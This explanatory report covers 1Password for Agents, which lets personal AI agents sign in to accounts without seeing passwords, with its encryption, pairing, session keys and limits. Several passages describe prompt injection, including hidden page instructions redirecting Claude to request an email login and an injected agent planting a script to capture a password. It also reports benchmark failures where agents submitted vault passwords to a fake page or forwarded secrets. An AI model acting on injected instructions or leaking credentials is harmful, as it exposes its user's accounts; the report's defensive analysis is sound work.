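# 1Password for Agents: how personal AI agents sign in to accounts without seeing the passwords

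## What 1Password launched, and the problem it addresses

1Password for Agents is a service that lets AI agents sign in to a person's online accounts without receiving the passwords. 1Password, a company best known for its password manager, launched it on 22 October 2026. When an agent reaches a sign-in page, it sends a request, and if the account's owner approves, 1Password's software fills in the form. The company built the service for personal AI agents, which use websites and apps to carry out tasks for one person, such as booking travel. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots are two examples.

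### Vaults, agents and sign-in pages

A password manager keeps its user's passwords in an encrypted vault. Each entry in the vault, called an item, usually holds the web address, username and password for one account. An item can also produce one-time codes, which are short numbers, valid for seconds or minutes, that many websites ask for in addition to the password. Passwords and one-time codes are both credentials, which prove to a website who is signing in. When the user opens a sign-in page, the password manager finds the matching item and enters the credentials. This feature, called autofill, lets people use a long, different password for every account without remembering or typing any of them.

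A vault puts a lot of secrets in one place, so it matters who can open it. 1Password uses the customer's account password to encrypt the data and says that it never receives that password. An intrusion in November 2026 gave some evidence of how well this protects customers. According to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026), an attacker used an employee's account on GitHub, where the company stores its source code, to push malicious code to 1Password's backend services and copy some customers' names and email addresses. By the company's own account, the attacker never had access to the contents of vaults or to the keys that protect them. When 1Password disclosed the breach, it had not explained how the attacker got in or how many customers' details were copied.

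Personal AI agents need credentials because much of the work people want done requires signing in to their accounts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another example, the agent finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and, once the user agrees, starts a refund request. An agent can compare prices without signing in, but it can do little about the bill or the refund.

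A website recognizes an account holder by their credentials at sign-in and afterwards by a cookie, a small piece of data that the site stores in the browser. An agent often has neither. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot, for example, works in a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. It therefore can't use the cookies in its owner's browser. Some services can be used without the sign-in page through plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' apps, and OpenAI's directory has more than 10,000 of them. Where no plugin exists, the dot has to use the website and faces the same sign-in form as a human visitor.

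### The two older choices

Until recently, when an agent stopped at a sign-in page, its user had to choose between giving it the password and doing the task themselves (Cohen and Culea, 2026, *1Password for Claude*).

A user can quickly give an agent the password by typing it into the chat or including it in the original instructions, and the agent then enters it on the page. But the password becomes part of the text that the AI model reads, and a copy may stay in the conversation or in the agent's memory. *1Password Now Has A Tool For Logging Agents Into Your Accounts*, an October 2026 article on the site Lowyat.NET, points out that such a copy could leak even if the agent never misuses it. Anyone who has the password can also try it from any computer, for any purpose, until the owner changes it. An owner who has given it to several agents must then update each of them. According to Xcelcor,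 OpenAI advises users never to paste passwords or security codes into a conversation, and its protections for saved logins do not cover passwords shared that way.

An agent with a password in its memory can also leak it. This can happen through prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a web page, email or document as instructions. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, security researchers had shown by July 2026 that such text could make AI browsers leak credentials, and Anthropic's extension for Claude was among the products affected. An agent can leak a password even without hidden instructions, by doing what its user wanted in the wrong place.

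1Password tried to measure how often this happens. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes a test called SCAM, published in February, which put eight AI models through 30 workplace scenarios. The models had simulated tools: email, a web browser, forms to fill in, and a password vault that they could read. The traps lay inside ordinary work, such as a link to a fake sign-in page in an inbox that the user wanted checked. Each model went through every scenario three times with no special instructions and three times after reading a 1,200-word guide to security. Without the guide, average safety scores ran from 35% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and every model made critical failures in every run, meaning actions that in real life would leak a password, lose money or compromise a system. Gemini 2.5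 Flash averaged 20 of them per run. Over all models and runs the guide cut critical failures from 287 to 10. (Meller's introduction gives a different count, 65 to 2, and speaks of six models.)

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the test, followed a link to a fake Microsoft 365 page, took the real password from the vault, submitted it, and only then warned the user that the address looked false. Meller cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4, asked to spot phishing websites (sites that imitate real ones to collect passwords), caught 99.6% of them. The models seem able to recognize scams, but they seem to check too late, or not at all, when they are working on another task.

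These figures call for caution because 1Password sells a remedy for the problem it measured, the tools were simulated, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The company did publish the scenarios and scoring for others to inspect. If the guide's couple of pages of advice prevent nearly all the failures, it is also harder for the company to argue that an agent must never hold a password. But the remaining failures can't be undone, since a stolen password works until its owner finds out and changes it.

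One scenario in SCAM also shows a limit of any product that works through a vault. The user asked the agent to send a colleague some meeting notes that had database passwords buried in the text. Without the guide, every model forwarded the notes in every run, with no warning. Blocking the agent's access to the vault would not have prevented this, because the passwords were in an email.

The other choice is to sign in by hand, which keeps the password away from the agent but takes the user's time. The agent stops, and the user takes over its browser, types the password, looks up the one-time code and hands the browser back. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* describes this as defeating the purpose of handing the task over. The delay is probably longest with agents that work in the background, because a task that reaches a sign-in page at two in the morning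 waits until somebody wakes up.

With this second option, a careful user could already keep a password secret without a password manager, because OpenAI provides a sign-in form that, by its account, passes a typed password to the dot's browser without showing it to the model. 1Password mostly saves the user work, since they confirm a request instead of finding and typing the password. The agent is still interrupted while it waits for approval.

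### The launch of 22 October 2026

1Password (2026) announced a service that lets personal AI agents use passwords and other credentials for tasks the user has approved, without seeing or storing them. In its press release, the company called the service a "trust layer" but did not define the term. It gave two reasons for building the service. The first is that people are handing credentials to agents as a shortcut, which leaves copies outside their owners' control. The second is that agents have moved from answering questions to tasks that require access to accounts, such as planning holidays, managing bills and preparing expense reports. Aashish Tripathi, the company's chief product officer, said that an agent should be able to do its job without "permanent access to everything behind the account".

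That last aim goes further than hiding a password. An agent that has signed in can act in the account whether or not it knows the password. 1Password acknowledges this on its product page, which advises users to review the task and the account before they approve.

The company also has a commercial reason, which it only hints at. John Torrey, its chief business officer, said people should be able to use whichever agents they like while keeping their passwords in one 1Password vault. Agent makers could store the passwords themselves, as OpenAI now does. A dot can take a login from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password. A single vault is more useful to a customer with agents from three companies than to a customer with one agent, because it saves updating a changed password in several places.

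When an agent reaches a sign-in page, 1Password shows the user, on their own device, which agent is asking, which credential it needs and why. The user approves or denies the request, and can choose between logins if the vault holds more than one for that website. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the username, password and any one-time code, and the agent continues the task. According to the product page, how often the user has to approve depends on the agent.

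1Password's promise that the agent never sees the secret applies to signing in to websites. The company also makes tools for coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer and need secrets such as API keys (passwords that one program uses to reach another). One of these tools supplies a project's secrets as a local file, and 1Password notes in its developer documentation that the agent can still read them. In the press release, 1Password mentions passwords and "secrets" together, so a reader could easily think the promise covers both.

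### Which agents work, and for whom

News reports disagreed about which agents customers could use at launch. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* listed all the main agents as already working, including Muse, Grok Bot, Claude Duet and dots. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) and TechRadar both reported that Muse and Grok Bot would connect first and the others later.

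1Password's product page confirms the second version. On launch day, 22 October, the company described the Muse and Grok Bot integrations as "rolling out over the coming days", so even those two were not yet available to everyone. It invited users of other agents to join a waitlist. The press release suggests that the Claude Duet integration was also still to come, since Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, said in it that 1Password would "soon" complete Duet's sign-ins.

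The largest change since then came on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI announced that dots could fill in logins from a personal 1Password vault, with the user's approval. OpenAI limits this to "supported websites", and Xcelcor found that it has not published a list of them.

| Agent | What it does | Sign-in through 1Password for Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Turns a goal into a plan and keeps working on it as circumstances change | Rollout due in the days after 22 October 2026 |
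| Grok Bot (SpaceXSI) | Works across a user's tools, inboxes and websites | Rollout due in the days after 22 October 2026 |
| dots (OpenAI) | Take on continuing responsibilities for one person inside ChatGPT | Announced in October, available since 2 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Carries out longer tasks, such as analyzing files on a computer | Announced in October as coming soon |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Works inside the tools that a team already uses | Announced in October as coming soon |
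| Townie (Town) | Drafts, schedules and follows up from a user's email and calendar | Announced in October as coming soon, for web and iOS |

1Password named other partners, including Browserbase, Browser Use, KERNEL, the AI search company Perplexity and the finance company Ramp, but gave no dates for them.

1Password includes the service in all its Individual and Family plans at no extra charge, and new customers can try those plans free for 14 days. The launch did not include business accounts, which is a little surprising because so much of the press release is about work. For example, it quotes Town's chief executive on security teams being able to "say yes".

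1Password hosts accounts at three addresses, but at launch the service covered only those at 1Password.com. Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026) reported that accounts at 1Password.eu and 1Password.ca were excluded for the time being, and TechRadar reported the same exclusion. 1Password itself says, less specifically, that availability can vary by integration, region, device and sign-in method. The exclusion could now affect more people than it did in October, because OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland on the same day that it added the 1Password connection. Unless 1Password has since lifted the restriction, a European with an account at 1Password.eu can have a dot but cannot connect it to their vault.

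### From Browserbase to 1Password for Agents

1Password for Agents is 1Password's third product of this kind in about a year. On 8 October 2025 the company announced Secure Agentic Autofill, its name at the time for autofill that an AI agent requests and a person approves. It was in early access and available only through Browserbase, which runs browsers on its own servers for AI agents to use. The customers were mostly software developers. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) presented it to them as a way to stop hardcoding secrets. Hardcoding a password means writing it directly into a program, where anyone who can read the code can see it.

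The second product, 1Password for Claude, launched on 16 July 2026 for ordinary users. It works with Anthropic's Claude when Claude operates the browser on the user's own computer. At launch it ran only on Macs and was available on business, family and individual plans. It requires each company's desktop app and browser extension. According to 1Password's support pages, the product fills in usernames, passwords and one-time codes but does not support passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key stored on a device. It also may not work properly on websites with a "Sign in with Google" button.

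Cohen and Culea wrote at the July launch that agents had previously had no secure and easy way to use credentials without exposing them. Nine months earlier, the company had said much the same about its Browserbase integration, so the improvement in July was presumably ease of use. An earlier statement by Meller is harder to reconcile with the launch. In February, five months before 1Password for Claude came out, he wrote in the SCAM results that both model makers and credential providers had more work to do before 1Password would consider it safe to use agents for signing in. However, SCAM tested models that could read the vault, which Claude cannot do in the July product, so the company may reasonably have thought it had done its part of the work.

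The October 2026 launch extended the idea from one agent to many, including agents like dots that run in a remote browser on a company's servers. 1Password still offers the Browserbase integration to partners whose agents run on Browserbase, according to its developer documentation. 1Password for Claude remains a separate product with its own setup and security documentation, so a Mac user could let Claude sign in to websites through 1Password months before the promised connection to Claude Duet.

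## How a password is used without the agent seeing it

All three of 1Password's products for agents are designed to let an agent make 1Password use a credential that the agent can't read. A design hides the password if, after the owner changes it both on the website and in the vault, the next sign-in gives the agent exactly the same information as the last one. By this definition, the agent may still know other things, such as the username.

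Payment cards work in a similar way. A shop's terminal can get a card's chip to authorize a payment, but it can't copy the secret key inside, because the chip sends out only the result of a calculation. Passkeys do much the same for websites. Passwords are harder to protect because the website has to receive the password itself, so it will be readable in a browser for at least a moment, whatever software enters it. 1Password can only influence which browser that is, which page is open, and who can see the page at that moment.

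Whether an agent sees a password also depends on what counts as the agent. An agent consists of an AI model, the software that feeds the model text and images and carries out its commands, and often a browser on a company's servers. For 1Password for Claude, 1Password says that passwords never enter the model's context (the material the model works from) or pass through Anthropic's infrastructure. In its October press release, 1Password made a narrower promise for OpenAI's dots, saying only that passwords "aren't exposed to the AI model". A dot uses a remote browser, so a password could be hidden from the model but still be present on a machine that OpenAI controls.

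The 2026 research project CapSeal applies the same idea to API keys. A program normally sends its API key with every request, so software that keeps the key from an agent has to forward each request itself and could block some of them. A website, however, usually needs the password only once and then relies on a cookie, so a password manager is not involved after the sign-in.

### From the vault to the website

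1Password has described the password's route in detail for two products, 1Password for Claude and the Browserbase integration.

| Where the password is | 1Password for Claude | Browserbase integration |
|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Encrypted, on the user's Mac | Encrypted, on the user's computer |
| On its way to the browser | Encrypted, passing through a relay on the same Mac | Encrypted, crossing the internet to Browserbase's servers |
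| In 1Password's browser extension | Encrypted in memory, for nine hours at most | Arrives encrypted; the extension decrypts it to fill in the form |
| In the sign-in form | Readable, in a browser on the user's Mac | Readable, in a browser on Browserbase's servers |
| On its way to the website | Encrypted by the browser's ordinary secure connection | The same |
| At the website | Readable on arrival | The same |

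Once the user approves a request from Claude, a copy of the password leaves the encrypted vault. According to 1Password, it travels only from 1Password's desktop app to 1Password's browser extension. Claude's extension exchanges messages with 1Password's extension, but these carry requests, item descriptions, and reports of success or failure. The password doesn't pass through 1Password's or Anthropic's servers on its way to the form.

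The transfer needs protection even though it stays on one computer, because a relay on the Mac passes messages between 1Password's app and its extension. The app and extension encrypt those messages with a protocol based on Noise, so the relay can't read or change them.

Noise is a published set of building blocks for encrypted channels. Its central step is a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two programs agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. Both programs start with a public value g. One picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ. Each then raises what it received to the power of its own secret number, so both end up with gᵃᵇ. In the arithmetic used, raising a value to a power is quick, but working back from gᵃ to a would take impractically long. An eavesdropper who records both messages therefore can't feasibly compute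 gᵃᵇ, from which the programs derive their encryption keys. In 1Password's version, each program also proves its identity to the other, which stops a third program from posing as the browser extension.

The extension keeps the approved item in memory and never writes it to disk. It encrypts the item with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that uses a 256-bit key and detects any change to the data. The extension destroys its copy when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. The copy can therefore outlast the sign-in, presumably because some websites ask for the password more than once during a task. The nine-hour limit matters if the agent crashes or otherwise never signals that it has finished.

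It's hard to judge how much protection the encryption in memory adds. The keys come from secrets that belong to one agent session (one run of the agent), so another session can't open the item. But a program that can read the extension's memory might find the keys there too. 1Password lists this sort of attacker among its accepted risks: anyone with administrative access to the Mac, or who can run software under the user's login, can interfere with these protections.

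In the Browserbase integration, the agent works in a remote headless browser, which runs without a visible window and has its own copy of 1Password's extension. After approval, the desktop app on the user's computer sends the item containing the password to that extension over an encrypted channel. This channel also uses Noise, so any equipment between the two handles only encrypted data. 1Password says the extension then enters only what the form requires.

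1Password and Browserbase also exchange new keys after every fill, so someone who records encrypted traffic and later breaks into the server can't use the current key to decrypt the earlier recordings. 1Password calls this "post-compromise security", but cryptographers usually call it forward secrecy and use 1Password's term for the ability to recover after a break-in. New keys don't protect a password filled while the intruder is still on the server, because the password is readable there.

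Neither description is of 1Password for Agents. 1Password's support index lists separate articles on the security of 1Password for Claude and of 1Password for Agents. Clubic's *1Password s'ouvre aux agents IA mais snobe Google et Microsoft* reports that 1Password also warns that protections vary between integrations. However, Clubic also reports that John Torrey of 1Password said 1Password for Agents builds on the Claude integration and extends it to agents that don't depend on the user's desktop computer.

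Agents with a remote browser, such as dots, can't use the same route as on the Mac, because the password has to leave the user's device to reach the form, as it does with Browserbase. Engadget was therefore wrong about these agents when it reported at launch that keeping usernames, passwords and one-time codes out of each agent's view stops them from spreading beyond the user's own devices.

### The moment of filling

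The password is briefly in the sign-in form as plain text. The dots on the screen would hide it from an agent that used only screenshots, but many agents also read the page's contents directly, where the actual characters are available.

1Password for Claude deals with this by having the agent stop viewing the page during sign-in. First, 1Password checks that the page matches a website saved in the item. Claude then stops reading and tracking the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and verifies that it was submitted. If it was, 1Password reports success and Claude looks at the page again, by which time the password should be gone. If the submission failed, 1Password empties every field it filled before it tells Claude. Cohen and Culea also mention a check, after filling, that the page doesn't expose any secrets.

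With ordinary autofill, people often click the sign-in button themselves. Claude can't do this, because it would have to look at a page containing the password to find the button.

1Password describes no mechanism that would force Claude's extension to stop reading, so the pause seems to depend on Anthropic's software doing what the two companies agreed. That is a weaker guarantee than encryption, but it's better than relying on the AI model to follow instructions. If the software around the model carries out the pause, a model misled by a prompt injection can't skip it. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* also tells the company's own customers that Claude never sees the password or one-time code.

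1Password describes this moment more briefly for the other two products. In its Browserbase documentation, 1Password says the extension fills in the login details and signs in, with no mention of a pause or of clearing the form. On the 1Password for Agents product page, 1Password says it removes the credential once the website accepts the login, so that the agent can't read or reuse it.

### What the promise depends on

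This design keeps the password from the agent only if several conditions hold. The agent must stop reading the page while the password is filled in, and no part of the password may remain where the agent can read it when it resumes. Whoever runs the browser must not copy or misuse the password as it passes through. The page must be the genuine sign-in page, with no code that steals what people enter. These conditions probably all hold in an ordinary sign-in to a well-run website.

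A failed sign-in is the most common of them. If the user has changed a password on the website but forgotten to update the vault, 1Password fills in the old one and the website rejects it. Many websites then load a new page with an empty password field. Others check the password without reloading the page, then show an error message above the form and leave the rejected password in the field.

It is unclear whether 1Password's promise to clear the fields covers the second kind of website. For Claude, 1Password promises to clear them if the submission fails, and it verifies that "the submission actually happened". On this kind of website, the submission happens but the website rejects the login. The extra check that Cohen and Culea describe should catch the leftover password, as long as it runs after the website has responded. For 1Password for Agents, the product page covers only logins that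 the website accepts.

A badly built website could also expose the password despite the clearing, by putting the form's contents into the address of the next page, where the agent would see them. This is rare, and no password manager can do much about it.

A leak of this kind would usually do limited harm, because a password the website has just rejected is probably out of date. It would do more harm if the password was correct and the sign-in failed for another reason, such as an expired one-time code or a test to block bots. An old password can also be useful to an attacker if its owner still uses it, or something close to it, on another site.

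### A browser on someone else's servers

On the user's own Mac, the person controlling the browser is normally the password's owner. The main exception is malware. In its article on the connection between its app and the browser, 1Password says it can't detect whether malware is controlling a browser, or stop an infected browser from connecting to the app. This is an old problem for password managers and has little to do with agents.

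A remote browser runs on a machine that somebody else owns. The encrypted channel protects the password until it arrives, but then the extension has to decrypt it and put it into the form. A company that controls the server could in principle read the browser's memory, install an altered browser, or record the page during the fill. It could also ignore any agreement that the agent should not view the page during that time.

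The company that supplies the browser often also makes the agent. Browserbase, for example, makes Director, the agent its integration works with. OpenAI is in the same position with dots. In these cases, "the agent never sees the password" can be true of the AI model and of the agent's normal operation, but that doesn't rule out the company being able to see the password. The user is relying on the company's honesty and competence for that.

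1Password claims that, with Browserbase, encryption all the way to the remote browser's web page ensures that the data "cannot be leaked accidentally". This careful wording seems right to me.

Accidental exposure is the more likely danger, because servers keep logs and recordings for many reasons. When the integration launched, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that credentials would not appear in Browserbase's logs or code repositories.

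A dishonest operator would gain less from the password than it might seem, because it already controls a browser that is signed in to the account and can read and do whatever the website allows until that session ends. With the password, it could also come back later from another machine or try the same password elsewhere. An outside intruder who breaks into the server after the fill may find a signed-in browser, which gives similar access, but should find no password, while one who is there during the fill can take both.

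If that happened, the user might have little information to help them investigate. SiliconANGLE listed detailed audit logs among the features of the 2025 launch, but 1Password still says in its developer documentation that users will be able to see them "in the future".

One way to rely less on the operator is confidential computing, which 1Password uses on some of its own servers. The sensitive program runs in an enclave, a part of the server whose memory the hardware prevents anyone else from reading, including the server's administrators. 1Password says its apps check an enclave before sending it anything. The enclave presents a document, signed by Amazon's cloud service, that contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the exact code it is running. The app checks that 1Password signed that code and that the release appears in a public log that 1Password doesn't control. If any check fails,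 the app refuses to connect.

A remote browser inside such an enclave could, in theory, prove to the user's device that nobody had altered it. 1Password doesn't mention agents in its article on the system. A browser would also be awkward to run in an enclave, because 1Password's enclaves can reach only approved destinations, while an agent's browser has to open almost any website and run the code it finds there.

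### Hostile scripts and lookalike pages

Once the password is in the form, any script running on the page may be able to read it. Criminals who break into online shops sometimes add a script that copies whatever customers enter. 1Password accepts this risk for the Claude product and points out that people face the same risk when they sign in by hand. In its article on ordinary autofill, 1Password also treats autofill's protection as ending once the password is filled in, and advises extra caution on untrusted or malicious websites.

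1Password says its quick submission of the form helps reduce the risk. Speed probably protects the password better from the agent than from a hostile script, which can copy a field the instant its contents change.

Some agents can run their own code in a web page, which may create a risk that a person signing in by hand doesn't face. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection might leave a script on the sign-in page before it asks for the login. The script would copy the password while the agent has stopped reading the page, as agreed, and the agent could collect the copy afterwards. 1Password's list of accepted risks covers scripts on the page in general but doesn't discuss this case. The agent's maker would have to prevent it, for example by blocking such code on sign-in pages, or 1Password would have to reload the page before filling in the form.

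The design does much better against lookalike sites, such as the fake Microsoft 365 page that fooled Claude Opus 4.6 in the SCAM test. 1Password for Claude compares the page with the websites saved in the item and doesn't fill in the login if they don't match. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the page looks or on the model's judgment of it. The user can't override the rule by accident either, because any other item they pick in the approval prompt must also match the page.

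1Password describes this matching as a standard safeguard of its autofill engine, so 1Password for Agents very likely has it too. In the Browserbase integration, the agent asks for items that match the website named in the user's instructions. According to SiliconANGLE, 1Password says that choosing the right credentials automatically helps prevent phishing in this integration too.

Matching relies on the address in the item being correct, so it won't help somebody who first saved the login on a fake site. It also doesn't protect against a real site that criminals have taken over. And when 1Password doesn't fill in the form on a fake page, a user may think it's a fault and paste the password into the chat to get the task done, which gives the agent the password while the fake page is still open.

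### What the agent still learns

The agent can still see some details of an account when the password is hidden. In 1Password for Claude, it can list the items the user has approved and see each one's title, username or email address, and saved websites. 1Password compares this to the suggestions its extension normally displays on a page. The agent needs some of this information to pick the right login when there are several. Cohen and Culea's statement that Claude "never sees the vault item" is therefore a little too strong.

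These details are usually harmless, and the user's agent will often have the email address already. Titles can reveal more, because people write them for themselves. A title might name a clinic or a divorce lawyer, and some people add a hint about the password. Users of the Claude product would do well to check the titles of the items they approve.

Engadget went further in its launch coverage of 1Password for Agents, writing that agents would never receive the username. In its press release, 1Password promised to keep "passwords, secrets, and credentials" from agents and didn't mention usernames. 1Password may have told Engadget this directly, or Engadget may have taken "credentials" to include usernames, as many people do. If 1Password did promise to withhold usernames, the new service differs from the Claude product in that respect. The promise would be hard to keep, since many websites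 display the account holder's name or email address as soon as the agent is signed in.

Browserbase learns less about each item and, according to 1Password, can't see a list of the user's items. However, it may be able to tell that an item matching a request exists, even if the user denies the request. An agent could in principle find out where the user has accounts by asking about one bank after another. This would be hard to do without the user noticing, because each request for a login that exists should bring up a prompt on their computer.

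An agent might also know a password because it created the account. On the product page for 1Password for Agents, 1Password says it saves any new account information in the user's vault, but doesn't explain who chooses the new password. If 1Password generates the password and fills it in, the agent doesn't need to see it. If the agent makes up the password and types it into the registration form, it already knows the password before 1Password saves it.

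## How 1Password identifies the agent that asks

Before 1Password shows a user a request, it has to know where the request came from. Otherwise any program that could reach 1Password could claim to be Muse and ask for a bank login. 1Password wrote in its October press release, and repeats on its 1Password for Agents product page, that an agent at a sign-in form "uses a unique digital key to verify its identity to 1Password".

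1Password doesn't explain in either place who issues the key, where the agent keeps it, or what the agent signs with it. "Unique" could mean one key for all of Muse, one for each user's Muse, or one for each agent session. 1Password has published much more about how it identifies Claude, and a little about Browserbase. Those two cases show what such a key can do, but 1Password may have built the newer service differently.

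Identifying an agent can mean finding out which company's software is asking, which run of that software it is, or whether that run is doing what the user wanted. A key is good evidence of the company and weaker evidence of the run, but it is no evidence of whether the agent is doing what the user wanted.

### What a signature proves

The "digital key" is most likely a private key for making digital signatures. Each private key has a matching public key, which others can use to check signatures but not to make them.

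Schnorr's method, a well-known example, uses the same arithmetic as the Diffie–Hellman exchange. The agent's private key is a secret number x, and its public key is gˣ. To identify itself, the agent picks a new random number k and sends gᵏ. The checker replies with a random number c, and the agent returns s = k + cx. The checker tests whether gˢ equals gᵏ · (gˣ)ᶜ. Someone who doesn't know x has almost no chance of passing, and s doesn't reveal x because k hides it. To sign a message, the agent computes c from the message and gᵏ, which ties the signature to that message.

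A valid signature proves that whoever made it could use the private key. To identify the signer as "Muse", somebody must have already recorded that the matching public key belongs to Muse. A thief who copies the private key will also pass the test. The value of 1Password's key therefore depends on how the company first connects it to an agent and who can read it afterwards. Neither detail is in the launch material.

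### How Claude pairs with 1Password

1Password for Claude makes this first connection through pairing. According to Anthropic's support site, the user can start pairing in the settings of Claude's desktop app or from a prompt that appears in the chat when a task needs a login. Claude's app then contacts 1Password's app on the same Mac, and 1Password uses macOS to find out who published the program contacting it.

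macOS can tell because of code signing. A developer signs a hash of its program with a private key, and Apple issues a certificate that links the key to the developer. If anyone alters the program later, the hash no longer matches. 1Password requires a valid signature, an entry for the app on its own list of trusted partners, and proof that Anthropic's verified Apple developer team published it. It rejects every other program.

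This keeps out malware that only copies Claude's name and icon. It also keeps out legitimate programs whose makers have no agreement with 1Password, so an independent developer can't connect a homemade agent this way.

If Claude's app passes, 1Password shows the user the app's name and the 1Password account it wants to use. Once the user confirms, 1Password remembers the pairing for that account. Pairing only allows the app to ask for passwords and doesn't release any.

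### Separate keys for each agent session

Pairing identifies the app, but the app may run many tasks. Whenever a new agent session starts, Claude's app declares an identifier for it, and 1Password creates a set of cryptographic keys tied to that identifier. Every later request must include proof that the sender has those keys.

The keys are needed partly because Claude's browser extension sends requests to 1Password's extension through the browser's ordinary messaging system. 1Password assumes that other extensions might try to do the same, so it rejects requests that lack the proof. The keys also separate Claude's own sessions, so a session sorting photographs can't use an airline login approved for one booking a flight.

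1Password compares the arrangement to OIDC, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. A website with such a button trusts Google to identify the user, and 1Password similarly trusts Claude's app to identify the session. 1Password can verify that two requests used the same session's keys, but not whether they belong to the same task. If a bug made the app run two tasks under one identifier, 1Password would treat them as one session, and each task could use logins the user had approved for the other.

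1Password lists its trust in the Claude app among its accepted risks. A compromised Claude app could make requests itself, but the user would still have to approve each one in a prompt that names the app. That is a safeguard, but the prompt would look normal because the request would come from Claude's app.

Code signing identifies a program's publisher and detects tampering with its files, but a genuine program can still have bugs. Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, calls code signing a strong signal that falls short of proof rooted in hardware. A typical consumer laptop has no equivalent of the enclaves that let some cloud servers prove exactly which program is running.

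Culea, who works on these products at 1Password, proposes a stricter design for agents on a user's own computer. A trusted app such as 1Password would keep a long-lived private key in the computer's security chip, which never releases it. The app would check the agent's code signature at every request, then issue the agent a credential valid for at most ten minutes. 1Password describes the code-signing check in the current Claude product as part of pairing, after which the product relies on the session keys. Culea presents the full design as a goal for the industry and writes that nobody, including 1Password, has built all of it.

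### Pairing with an agent on the web

Browserbase's agent, Director, runs on the web, so macOS has no program on the user's computer whose signature it could check. 1Password instead checks that it is pairing with director.ai, the agent's web address, and rejects anything else. The user clicks a button in Director, signs in at 1Password.com and returns to Director to finish. According to Wang, 1Password also shows during setup what the remote browser will be able to request. A user can pair Browserbase with only one device at a time, and pairing a second disconnects the first.

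1Password doesn't explain in its developer documentation how it performs the check. It probably relies at least partly on the website's security certificate, which proves that a server controls a particular web address. If so, the check identifies Browserbase about as well as code signing identifies Anthropic, but it gives less information about the software. An intruder could alter Director on Browserbase's servers without changing the web address, whereas an outsider who alters Claude's app on a Mac breaks its signature.

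The documentation also doesn't mention separate keys for each run of Director. The two companies exchange new keys after every fill, which protects earlier traffic, but nothing suggests that 1Password can use these keys to tell one task from another. 1Password partly makes up for this by asking the user to approve every autofill request.

Muse is more like Director than like Claude on a Mac. Each user's Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer on a server) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The user's device can't check the signature of a program running there, so 1Password presumably has to trust Meta to identify each user's machine.

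This is why the missing details about the "unique digital key" matter. If Meta used one key for all of Muse, a thief who copied it might be able to pose as the agent of anyone who had connected Muse to 1Password. If each user had a separate key, the theft would affect only one person. If each session had its own key, the stolen key would soon stop working. In each case, the thief would still need the user to approve a request.

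If the AI model can read the key, a prompt injection could make the model reveal the key, just as it could make the model reveal a password. Meta could prevent this by keeping the key in separate software that signs requests for the model.

### A genuine agent with the wrong goal

Suppose a user asks Claude to find a cheaper internet plan. One comparison page contains hidden instructions for AI systems to confirm the customer's current contract by searching their email. Claude mistakes these for part of its task, opens the real sign-in page of the user's email provider and asks 1Password for the login.

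Every identity check succeeds, and 1Password correctly identifies the agent, even though the agent is now following a stranger's instructions. Anthropic published the app, the user paired it, and the request carries the keys of the session the user started. The page is also genuine, so it matches the item in the vault. The agent's signature would be just as valid if the user had asked it to search the email, so the signature can't show who gave the instructions.

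1Password receives a description of what Claude is trying to do, sometimes with a short reason. It treats both as unverified, which is sensible because a misled agent would write the reason itself. The user has to check whether the request fits the task, for example by noticing that comparing internet plans shouldn't require access to email.

Culea proposes a partial technical remedy in which the agent needs a token for each action. The token lasts about a minute and contains a hash of the declared purpose. In Culea's example, a developer asks a coding assistant to open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. While doing this, the assistant reads text containing instructions to delete a branch and publish unfinished code. The server rejects both actions because the assistant has a token only for the pull request.

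The protection seems to come mostly from the narrow permission behind the token. In Culea's sequence, the agent records the purpose and requests the token itself, so a misled agent could presumably declare a new purpose. The server would then have to refuse because the user never allowed that kind of action. Culea acknowledges that an action can also match the declared purpose and still not be what the user wanted. 1Password for Claude doesn't have these tokens yet, and they would work only with services that check them, which ordinary websites with password forms don't do.

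### What the website learns

The agent's key identifies it to 1Password, not to the website. The website may receive only a correct username, password and one-time code, and treat the sign-in as the customer's own. Some websites, such as banks, also check for signs of automation, but 1Password doesn't describe sending websites any proof that an agent is signing in or that the account's owner approved it.

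Web Bot Auth is a scheme that lets agents identify themselves to websites. Browsers and bots already send a line of text that identifies them, but any program can put a false name there. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Meunier and Major, 2026) replaces this with a signature. The company that operates an agent publishes its public key in a directory at a standard web address. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and adds a Signature-Agent header with the directory's location. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

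Web Bot Auth is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it. Browserbase already adopted Web Bot Auth in September 2025 with Cloudflare and Stytch, a month before launching its 1Password integration. Browserbase treats the two systems as separate parts of an agent's identity, with Web Bot Auth proving who the agent is and 1Password giving it access to credentials.

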